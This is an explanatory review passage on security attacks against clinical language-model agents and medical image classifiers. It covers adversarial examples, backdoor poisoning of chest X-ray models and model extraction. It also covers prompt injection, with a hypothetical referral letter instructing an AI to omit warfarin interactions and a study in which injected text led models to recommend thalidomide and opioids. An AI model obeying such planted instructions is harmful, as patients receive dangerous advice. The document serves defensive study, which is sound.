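# Attacks on clinical language-model agents: prompt injection, manipulated retrieval, poisoned training data and model extraction

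## What a clinical language-model agent reads, remembers and can do

A clinical language-model agent is software that hospitals and clinics use to write notes, summarise patient records and advise on diagnosis and treatment. It is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text one fragment at a time. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can also look things up, keep information from one session to the next, or act in other software, for example by filing a draft letter or preparing a prescription. The most common clinical tools of this kind draft a note from a recorded consultation. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found them at 73% of US hospitals in 2025.

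An attack on a clinical language-model agent is a deliberate attempt to make it write something false, take an unauthorised action, or reveal information about patients or the model. Many of these attacks don't require breaking into the hospital's computer systems, because the agent works by reading, and much of what it reads comes from people the hospital does not employ.

### The parts of an agent

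Most hospitals do not train the underlying language model, called the base model, themselves. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that most developers lack the data and computing power to do so. Developers instead adapt an existing model, write instructions for it, or connect it to a store of documents. Outside companies therefore supply much of the software. Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers, 61% had tools from their electronic health record vendor, and 29% had developed some of their own.

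Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for one task, such as a few thousand of a hospital's old discharge letters. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so it affects every later answer. A system prompt, which does not change the parameters, is a block of standing instructions, such as how to format a note or which actions need approval. The developer writes it, and the software places it before each exchange.

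The context is everything the model receives for one answer: the system prompt, parts of the patient's record, any documents the software has fetched, the conversation so far, and sometimes images. The software joins all the text into one long sequence, and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to give the system prompt precedence, but that precedence is a learned tendency. Instructions have no separate channel, so a sentence in a referral letter could imitate one.

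A hospital's guidelines are too long to include in every context, so many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a common design, the software cuts the documents into passages beforehand and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts each incoming question in the same way, picks the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and puts only those passages into the model's context.

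*Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) divides an agent's memory into short-term memory, which holds the current conversation, and long-term stores of past consultations and more general knowledge. It also describes a controller that determines what to save and when to recall it. Long-term memory can spare a doctor from explaining a care plan twice, but it can also carry text between users. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes agents that save past interactions and later retrieve them as worked examples for new queries.

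Tools let the model do more than write text. The model produces a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and giving the details it needs. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model's context. The documentation agent in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has four tools, which retrieve a record, summarise a history, draft a note and prepare a referral. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) analyses a healthcare assistant in which software called an orchestrator plans the order of tool calls and executes them, while a separate platform supplies the record data. An attacker may find one of these other components easier to reach than the language model.

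### From consultation to signed note

An ambient scribe is the simplest case. In *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account from the Cleveland Clinic, the patient consents, a device records the conversation, and the software turns the recording into a formatted draft in the electronic record. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft. To produce the draft, a speech-recognition model usually transcribes the recording and the language model condenses the transcript. *Beyond human ears* notes that some scribes write the draft straight into the record system, while others are separate from it and require the clinician to transfer the text by hand.

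Once a clinician signs the draft, it becomes part of the patient's record, where the next doctor and the next agent will read it as fact. It therefore matters how many errors the clinician catches during review. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners (GPs), 32% of the 141 scribe users reported errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant to critical implications. A sentence planted by an attacker would reach the clinician among ordinary errors like these.

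Some GPs also use scribes for advice. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) asked GPs to describe in their own words how they used scribes. Of the current users who answered, 86% mentioned documentation, 9% described help with clinical decisions, such as listing possible diagnoses or checking a management plan, and 4% described help with prescribing. The researchers class help with clinical decisions as use beyond the product's intended purpose.

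### A question about warfarin

Suppose a hospital has an agent that drafts notes, reads referral letters from outside clinics, searches a store of guidelines and proposes orders for a doctor to approve. The patient in this example is a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. Warfarin slows blood clotting. Too much can cause serious bleeding and too little can allow a stroke, so doctors use a regular blood test, the INR, to measure how long the blood takes to clot and adjust the dose. Many common medicines, including several antibiotics, strengthen or weaken warfarin's effect.

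A patient who takes warfarin went to an outside clinic with an infection, and the clinic sent a letter recommending an antibiotic. Her hospital doctor asks the agent whether she can take it. The agent calls a tool that fetches her medication list, her latest INR and the letter. It then searches the guideline store for the antibiotic together with warfarin, and the closest passages are added to the model's context. The model uses all this to write a recommendation, perhaps for a different antibiotic, or for the same one with an early blood test. It then fills in an order for the test, which the hospital's software sends to the laboratory only after the doctor approves it on screen.

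*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the dominant healthcare deployment as a constrained agent of this type, which retrieves evidence, drafts documents and proposes actions for a clinician to confirm. TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness* reports that 44% of 202 US healthcare professionals told Philips, which sells health technology, that they already use AI to identify dangerous drug combinations.

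### Where other people's text enters

Each step in the warfarin case depends on text that somebody else wrote. The table lists the fictional agent's entry points, including those that open long before the patient arrives.

| Entry point | Who can write there |
|---|---|
| Speech during the consultation | Patient, relatives, clinician, anyone else in the room |
| Portal messages, intake forms, uploaded files | Patient, or anyone with the patient's login |
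| Referral letters, outside notes and images | Outside clinic, its employees and software suppliers, anyone who can alter a document on its way |
| The hospital's own record | Employees with access, and agents whose earlier drafts a clinician signed |
| The question to the agent | Clinician, or anyone with the clinician's login |
| Guideline store | Publishers of the documents, and employees or vendors who add and update them |
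| Web pages and outside databases that tools consult | Owners of those sites and services |
| Long-term memory | Any user whose sessions the agent saves |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Agent vendor, hospital IT staff |
| Fine-tuning data | Authors of the original notes, and the employees or contractors who select and label them |
| Base model | Its developer, or whoever publishes an altered copy |

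Goh and colleagues name several of these routes, including imported clinical notes, external documents and open models that were tampered with before a hospital downloaded them. The routes differ in how many patients they can affect. A false line in the referral letter affects one patient, at least until another document repeats it. A false passage in the guideline store can affect every patient whose question retrieves it, and corrupted fine-tuning data can affect everyone who uses the model. Routes that affect more people tend to be harder to access. Any patient may message the hospital, and referring clinics are expected to send letters, but few people can alter the training data.

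### How many hospitals use agents, and what the agents may do

The best figures cover AI tools in general. Richwine and colleagues analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey and found that 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries (34%), summarise charts for nursing handoff (33%) and support decisions (54%), though the question on decision support did not separate language models from older predictive software. The survey covered what hospitals use AI for, but not what the software may read, change or send.

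Figures on agents in the narrower sense come mostly from companies with a commercial interest, and they disagree. Imprivata, which sells access-management software, commissioned a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security and AI strategy. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 28% of their organisations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, ran its own study with The Health Management Academy. *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness*, which Microsoft published in January 2026, gives a similar figure for testing, 43%, but only 3% for agents in live workflows. The two studies questioned different people at different times, and "agent" can mean different things. The lower figure is probably more accurate for clinical agents that act without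 approval. In *Health systems scale AI agents*, from Becker's Hospital Review, executives said that most of their agents do administrative work, and the chief digital officer of Mass General Brigham, a large Boston-area hospital group, said that it had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents.

There is even less evidence on permissions. In the Imprivata survey, 72% of respondents said that staff deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally, and only 17% thought their existing access controls would be adequate for agents without changes. In the same survey, 37% described how they assign agents an identity and permission limits as ad hoc or unapproved, according to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval*. Imprivata profits from alarm about this problem, so these numbers deserve some caution, but the concern does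 not depend on them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* observes that the connectors between agents and health records typically grant broad access, although privacy rules call for the minimum that a task needs. An agent that has to read one patient's cardiology history may be able to open that patient's whole record, and other patients' records as well.

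*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a case in which excess access exposed patient information without an attacker. In 2024, a meeting assistant joined a discussion among hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed what they said about seven patients, and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital.

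In British general practice, individual doctors often bring in the software themselves. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs used a scribe. Of those users, 63% had chosen it on a colleague's recommendation, while 26% had a practice that commissioned it. They counted 34 products. *Ambient AI in primary care* reported current use of only 14% among 1,003 respondents, so the true level is uncertain.

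### Describing an attack and measuring its success

Whether an agent is vulnerable depends on the attacker, so security researchers use a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers' goals into making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong output (a violation of integrity), and extracting information about its training data or the model itself (a violation of privacy). Some attackers of generative models also want to bypass developers' protections against misuse. A white-box attacker knows the system completely, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. Access means which entry points the attacker can write to, and how often.

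In the warfarin case, the attacker might be an employee of the outside clinic who wants the agent to recommend a dangerous dose, knows nothing about the model, and can edit one letter. A rival company that wants to copy the hospital's fine-tuned model doesn't need to alter any document, but it does need an account that can send a great many questions. A defence against the first attacker may do nothing to stop the second. An experiment that gives its attacker the model's parameters reveals little about what someone who can only edit one letter could achieve.

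The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful:

ASR = (number of attempts judged successful) ÷ (number of attempts)

The judge may be a person, a keyword search, or another language model. If researchers alter 100 referral letters and the judge counts 30 of the resulting answers as successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30%. The meaning of that figure depends on how the study defines success. One study might count any note that repeats a false dose, another only a proposed order for that dose, and a third only an order that a clinician considers likely to cause harm.

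An attack's reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish rates based on a single attempt from rates that count an attack as successful if at least one of many attempts works. Suppose an attack succeeds one time in ten, and each attempt is independent. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A paper could correctly report either 10% or 88% for the same attack on the same agent. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake of comparing such figures to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

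Clinical agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, which makes it harder to tell how many errors an attack caused. If the fictional agent recommends a wrong warfarin dose for 8 of 100 unaltered letters and 30 of 100 altered ones, the attack accounts for about 22 of the 30 errors.

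## What attacks on medical image classifiers showed

Much of the early research on attacks against medical AI dealt with image classifiers, which are programs that take an image and return a label from a fixed list, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" for a chest X-ray. A classifier can be written as a function f, where x is the list of the image's pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and f(x) is the label. Many classifiers also return a confidence score for each label. Attacks on a classifier are easier to define and measure than attacks on an agent because a classifier has no memory or tools and its answer is either right or wrong.

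### How small changes to many pixels add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually by computation, so that a model gives a wrong output. For an image that the classifier labels correctly, the attacker looks for a change δ that meets two conditions:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one. The limit ε is usually small enough that the altered image looks the same to a person. The altered image also has to be valid, so *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) adds the condition that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce the particular one the attacker wants.

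Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to find such a change:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from the correct label y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The method uses only that direction and moves every pixel by ε in a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that this method is designed for speed and doesn't look for the smallest change that works. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and trims the total change after each one to keep it within ε.

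A simple classifier shows how tiny changes to an image can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose it multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The image has 100 × 100 pixels, and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. For one healthy patient the score is −2, which gives a probability of 12%. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.02, or 2% of the range from black to white, brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel adds only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 to the score, but 10,000 of them add 4. The score rises to +2 and the probability to 88%.

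On an image of 10 × 10 pixels, the same attack would add only 0.04 to the score and leave the probability at about 12%. Random noise of the same strength would also barely change the larger image's score, because most of the small effects would cancel out. Deep neural networks are more complicated than this example, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the attack's small effects to add up in the same way.

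### Retinal, chest and skin images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial attacks worked on medical images. They built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. One was built to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a referral, one to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Some of the same researchers published a shorter article in *Science* in 2019.

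The researchers tried two kinds of attack. The first used 20 steps of projected gradient descent to compute a separate, faint change for each image. The second used a single visible patch designed to work on any image, in any position. They ran each attack twice, once with full access to the target classifier and once with access only to a separately trained classifier of the same design. As a control, they also pasted in patches made from ordinary medical images. The table gives the share of images that the target classifier still labelled correctly.

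| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint change, computed on the target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint change, computed on the other classifier | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, computed on the target | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, computed on the other classifier | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

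An accuracy of 0% on these two-way decisions means that the attacker controlled the answer completely, since guessing would get about half of them right if both labels were equally common. The classifiers' confidence averaged 100% under the faint changes computed on the target, so low confidence would not have revealed the attack. The researchers judged these changes invisible to people but did not report a test with radiologists or other specialists.

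They suggest that the main motive would be fraud. In one hypothetical case, an insurer requires a classifier to confirm that a mole needs surgery, and a dishonest dermatologist adds noise to borderline images so that the result is always positive. An insurer could also alter eye images so that the classifier doesn't recommend surgery, and so avoid paying for operations. In both cases the attacker already handles the images at work, so they don't need to break into anything.

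### Attacks on a classifier the attacker has never seen

The dermatologist would probably not have the insurer's classifier, and would have to compute the change on a substitute and hope that it transferred to the insurer's. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) studied how much this transfer depends on the similarity between the substitute and the target. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, and assumed an attacker who could alter images but could not query the target.

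They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the classifier ranks every pair backwards.

On retinal images, the attack worked best when the target and the substitute had the same design, the same training images and the same earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The target's AUC then fell from 0.94 to 0.00. When neither model had the ImageNet training, it fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Still without ImageNet training, it fell to 0.56 when the substitute learned from different patients' images, to 0.75 when the substitute also had half as many of those images, and to 0.80 when the substitute also had a different network design.

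ImageNet training also made attacks transfer better on chest X-rays, but it made them transfer worse on lymph-node images, where it did not improve the classifier's ordinary performance. A small private dataset did not reliably protect a classifier either. A retinal classifier trained from scratch on about 3,900 images performed almost the same under attack, but its AUC was only 0.61 to begin with. The version with ImageNet training had an AUC of 0.88 on unaltered images, which fell to 0.13 under attack.

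Bortsova and colleagues observe that earlier medical studies, including the one by Finlayson and colleagues, trained the target and the substitute on the same data. The near-total failures in the table above therefore reflect a well-informed attacker. Researchers also disagree about whether medical images are unusually easy to attack. *LatAtk*, a paper on attacks that concentrate on diseased areas, cites a finding by Ma and colleagues that medical images needed smaller changes than everyday photographs, although the altered images were also easy to detect. Bortsova and colleagues reply that Ma's team gave the attacker full access to the model. When Bortsova's team ran tests without that access, the changes became visible before they reached full strength.

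### Backdoors in imaging models

An attacker can also corrupt a classifier's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, which is called data poisoning. One form of data poisoning creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, put a backdoor into a classifier that detects 14 diseases on chest X-rays. They added a trigger, a black square between one and four pixels wide, to 40% of the training images and relabelled those images as showing one target disease. The network learned to associate the square with that disease. This attacker needs to alter the training database but doesn't need to know how the developer will train the model.

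The researchers counted an attack as successful when an image with the trigger came from a patient without the target disease, but the model's confidence in that disease met a chosen threshold. At a 90% threshold, even the single-pixel trigger succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 27% in a control with clean data. AUC on ordinary images stayed between 0.82 and 0.85, about the same as the control's 0.85, so a hospital that tested the model on ordinary X-rays would see little wrong. These figures are the best values during training. At the worst point, a three-pixel-wide trigger in the centre of the image succeeded only 67% of the time.

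The 40% poisoning rate is the least realistic part of the experiment. It means altering tens of thousands of X-rays, and anyone who can change that many nearly controls the dataset. The experiment shows that a backdoor can remain hidden from an ordinary accuracy test, but not how little poisoned data an attacker would need.

Nwadike and colleagues also exposed the trigger using heatmaps that show which parts of an image most influenced the answer. On triggered X-rays, the hot area moved from the lungs to the black square. This works because the trigger sits in one place. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024), a pilot study on a model that learned from both chest X-rays and text, tested both a patch and a trigger that alters the image's frequency pattern, which would probably be harder to find with a heatmap. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning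 Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports a different remedy, which is to fine-tune the poisoned model on a small amount of trusted, clean data. This greatly weakened the backdoor across a range of models, even when the defender did not know how the attacker had poisoned them.

### Copying a classifier from its answers

Model extraction is copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can copy some simple models with school algebra. The clearest case is logistic regression, the kind of model used in the pixel example above. If the model returns its probability p for an input x, the attacker can compute ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals w·x + β, where w is the list of weights and β is a constant. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and for a model with d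 inputs, d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find all d weights and β.

Suppose a risk calculator has two inputs. The attacker enters (0, 0) and gets a probability of 11.9%, which corresponds to a score of −2, so the constant is −2. Entering (1, 0) gives 26.9%, a score of −1, so the first weight is 1. Entering (0, 1) gives 50%, a score of 0, so the second weight is 2. After these three queries, the attacker can compute every answer the calculator will give, apart from rounding.

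Tramèr and colleagues tested model extraction on commercial prediction services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied a model trained on handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and one trained on census data with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Hiding the confidence values did not stop extraction. Attacks that used only the labels needed up to 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model the copies still matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs.

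None of the models that Tramèr and colleagues copied from these services was medical, and a deep network that reads X-rays has far more parameters than a logistic regression. But an attacker doesn't always need an exact copy. Tramèr and colleagues describe extraction as a possible first step towards evading a model, and the transfer results from Bortsova and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples computed on a close copy work much better against the target than those computed on a classifier trained on other data.

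### Where defences stand

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to label them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a classifier of handwritten digits, its error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In medical imaging, it has been only a partial defence. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites tests in which changes of ε = 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. It concludes that adversarial training rarely restores the original performance and often causes some loss of accuracy on ordinary images, which in a hospital means more wrong diagnoses even when there is no attack.

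A recent review of attacks and defences, *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025), still describes radiology systems as vulnerable to attacks that radiologists may be unable to see. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes a new detector, calls existing defences insufficient for medical imaging. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and Mirsky (2026) criticise earlier tests of defences because none considered an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. All five advanced defences they tested against such an attacker failed.

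Levy and colleagues recommend protecting the surrounding system instead, partly with digital signatures. A scanner could attach a cryptographic code to each image so that the hospital's software could detect any later change to the file. This would stop someone who alters X-rays on a hospital server, but it would not stop an attack like the one Finlayson and colleagues imagine, in which an ophthalmologist sticks a patch on the camera lens. The camera would then sign an image that already contains the attack.

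### Four questions for comparing attacks

Attacks on agents often have counterparts in imaging, but attacks with the same name can differ greatly in practice. To help compare them, the table lists what the attacker must change in each imaging attack, what access and skill that takes, what counts as success, and how many patients one alteration affects.

| Imaging attack | What the attacker changes | Access and skill | Success | Patients reached by one alteration |
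|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint computed change | Most pixels of one image | Access to the image file, a similar classifier, programming | Wrong label | One |
| Universal patch | Part of the image or the scene | Access to the camera or images, a similar classifier, programming | Wrong label | Everyone whose image includes the patch |
| Backdoor | Training images and their labels | Access to the training data | Chosen label when the trigger is present, normal accuracy otherwise | Everyone whose image carries the trigger |
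| Extraction | Nothing | An account that allows many queries, some mathematics | Copy gives the same answers | None directly |

Experiments and hospitals differ most in the access column. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists attacks on medical imaging, most of which assume a white-box attacker. Bortsova and colleagues consider a black-box attacker more realistic. Like the image attacker, the outside clinic's employee in the warfarin example reaches only one patient, but the employee needs a word processor and some medical knowledge rather than a substitute model and a program to compute the change to the image.

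Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that researchers should report the size and visibility of a change to an image along with the attack's success rate. They tested networks that had not been trained on the medical labels, so their figures are weak evidence about clinical systems, but the argument is sound. In the retinal tests by Bortsova and colleagues, for example, the one-step attack lowered AUC from 0.86 to 0.56 at ε = 0.01 and to 0.33 at ε = 0.06. The second result is much worse for the classifier, but a person could see the noise at that level.

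### What a limit on the change gives a tester

The limit ε keeps an attack hidden, and it also defines the set of altered images a tester has to consider. This set contains every valid image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. If ε is small enough, all of these images still show the same lung, so the correct label stays the same and a radiologist doesn't have to judge each one. The tester can use the gradient to search the set for the worst case. Two laboratories that use the same ε, images and pixel scale are testing against the same set of possible changes.

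Sometimes the tester can prove that no attack within the limit will succeed. In the pixel example, the sizes of the 10,000 weights add up to 200, so an attacker can move the score by at most 200 × ε. The patient's score was −2 and the label flips at 0, so no combination of changes can flip the label if ε is below 0.01.

Deep networks need more elaborate methods, such as randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with different random noise and returns the most common label. *The Evolving Security of the Internet of Vehicles*, a survey of machine-learning security, explains that the tester can then calculate from the spread of answers how far the image could change without changing the result. These guarantees hold only within the chosen limit. A bright patch on the lens changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a proof about faint changes to every pixel doesn't cover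 it.

Free text has no equally useful ε. There is no such thing as making a word 1% brighter, and the number of words that change is a poor guide to the change in meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not restart warfarin" alters one word and reverses the advice, while rewriting the whole letter in different words may alter nothing that matters. A tester can still set a limit, such as three changed words, and look for the worst case within it. But the employee at the outside clinic doesn't have to respect that limit, and can add a whole paragraph that looks perfectly normal. (An image can carry text too, and a model that reads both may follow written instructions hidden in a scan, which is a form of prompt injection.)

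Someone testing an agent therefore usually has to try a set of altered letters, notes or documents. If the agent handles them all correctly, the tester has learned about those attacks and perhaps similar ones, but has no proof that a differently worded attack would fail. Scoring is also harder, because the correct answer may change with the text, and someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the agent's reply is wrong and whether the error could harm the patient.

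## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in a model's context to change its output or actions. In the warfarin case, an employee of the outside clinic could add an instruction to the referral letter telling any AI system that reads it to leave drug interactions out of its answer. When the hospital doctor asks her usual question, the agent fetches the letter, and the model may follow the instruction as if the hospital had written it. The doctor would then see a recommendation for the antibiotic with no warning about bleeding.

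That attack is indirect, because the attacker's text arrives in material that the model reads. A direct injection is in the user's message. The user usually typed it, but malicious software on the user's computer can also add it before the message reaches the model. An attacker doesn't need an account on the hospital's system for an indirect injection, and the person who asks the question has no reason to suspect anything.

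The table compares prompt injection with related attacks.

| Attack | Who carries it out | What they do | Warfarin example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can write to material the agent reads | Add a command to that material | The letter tells the agent to omit drug interactions |
| Direct prompt injection | The user, or someone who can alter the user's message | Add a command to the message | A browser extension adds the same command to the doctor's question |
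| Jailbreak | The user | Try to make the model break its provider's rules | A doctor gets a note-writing tool to suggest a dose, which its provider has forbidden |
| Adversarial example | Someone who can alter an input, usually with a program that computes the change | Alter the input slightly | Faint noise on a scanned letter makes the software misread a dose |
| False clinical statement | Anyone who can write to material the agent reads | Assert something false, without a command | The letter reports an INR that nobody measured |

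These categories overlap. A jailbreak often works by direct prompt injection, since the user types commands that conflict with the system prompt. In practice, they differ because a user who jailbreaks a model wants the forbidden answer, unlike a doctor whose agent reads a letter with hidden instructions. An attacker can also use a program to search for a string of characters that makes a model follow a command. Such a string would be both a prompt injection and an adversarial example. The clinical experiments below mostly used ordinary sentences.

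### Why a model can mistake a letter for an order

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, t₁ to tₙ, which are short fragments such as a word or part of a word. From this sequence it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Tokens 1 to 400 might be the system prompt, 401 to 900 the letter, and 901 to 930 the question, but the formula has no separate place for instructions. The same calculation handles all 930 tokens, and any of them can influence the answer. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) write in *What the model knows but does not say* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

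The markers that developers put at the start and end of each part are also just tokens in the sequence. A model that has learned to prioritize the system prompt may not do so when it reads a letter that looks very different from its training examples.

Older software had a similar problem. If a clinic's website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type a command into the surname box and the database may run it. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never runs a surname as a command. This separation doesn't work for a language model that has to summarise a letter, because the model needs to interpret the letter's sentences, including any that contain instructions.

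Medical letters make the problem harder because they are full of legitimate instructions. An outside clinic may ask the hospital to repeat a blood test in three days or to stop a medicine before surgery, and a useful agent has to report those requests. If the agent ignored every command in a letter, it would leave out some of the most important information. It has to distinguish requests meant for the doctor from attempts to control the software, which an attacker can disguise as requests to the doctor.

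### Instructions added to a patient's messages

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested whether injected text could make commercial models recommend dangerous treatments to patients. In five of their 12 scenarios, the attack promoted red ginseng, for example as a treatment for diabetes or for a patient with rectal bleeding. Four promoted the opioid oxycodone for complaints such as a cough or a tension headache. One scenario each promoted meperidine, another opioid, for a patient whose antidepressant makes it dangerous; thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy; and methotrexate with ginseng in pregnancy. Thalidomide and methotrexate can cause severe birth defects.

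Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, the patient asked for treatment, and the model gave its main recommendation at turn 4. The patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, and the model gave follow-up advice at turn 6. In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's request at turn 3. For some scenarios, the added text used details about the patient to make the recommendation sound reasonable. For the most dangerous scenarios, it included invented guidelines or meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier research).

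The researchers tested three small, inexpensive models and ran each of the 12 scenarios three times per model with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. They counted an attack as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at turn 4.

| Model | Unsafe recommendation at turn 4 | Still present at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
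| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

The models' ordinary errors explain very little of the result at turn 4. Lee and colleagues report unsafe recommendations in 4 of the 108 control conversations, although another passage of the article mentions only one. At turn 6 of the opioid scenarios, however, 18 of 36 attacked conversations still contained the bad advice, but 10 of the 36 controls also contained mildly inappropriate advice by then. The injection may therefore account for only about half of the bad opioid advice at that turn.

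Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it every time. Lee and colleagues also report a 91.7% success rate for "extremely high-harm" scenarios, a figure that other papers have repeated. It is based on 36 conversations, but the article lists five such scenarios, which should give 45. The overall totals are more reliable.

In October 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. This time the program added the hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None recommended it in the control runs. In the one failed attack, Claude's answers at first reflected the injected text, but the model then corrected itself.

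Five runs are enough to show that the attack can work, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it does. A model that recommended thalidomide in 70% of attacked conversations would have about a 17% chance of doing so in all five runs. The three models were also tested in only one scenario, and developers have since released newer models.

The attacker in the experiment also had a lot of power. To add text to a patient's message before it reaches the model, an attacker would need to control a program between the two, such as a browser extension. Someone with that much control might not need prompt injection, because they could replace the model's answer on the patient's screen with their own.

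The position of the injected text probably mattered too, because developers train models to do what users ask and the attacker's instructions appeared to come from the user. A model might be more likely to ignore the same instructions in a referral letter, so the 94.4% figure can't be applied to the warfarin case. The models also had no patient records, guideline store or tools, and no clinician checked their advice. The study is good evidence about a patient who talks to a chatbot through compromised software, but weaker evidence about a hospital agent.

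Other studies support the finding that injected instructions can change medical advice. Hauke and colleagues cite one evaluation in which prompt injection affected both open and proprietary models on prevention, diagnosis and treatment. They also cite the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (MPIB), which found that an attack's success rate can differ greatly from the clinical harm it causes.

### Instructions written on a scan

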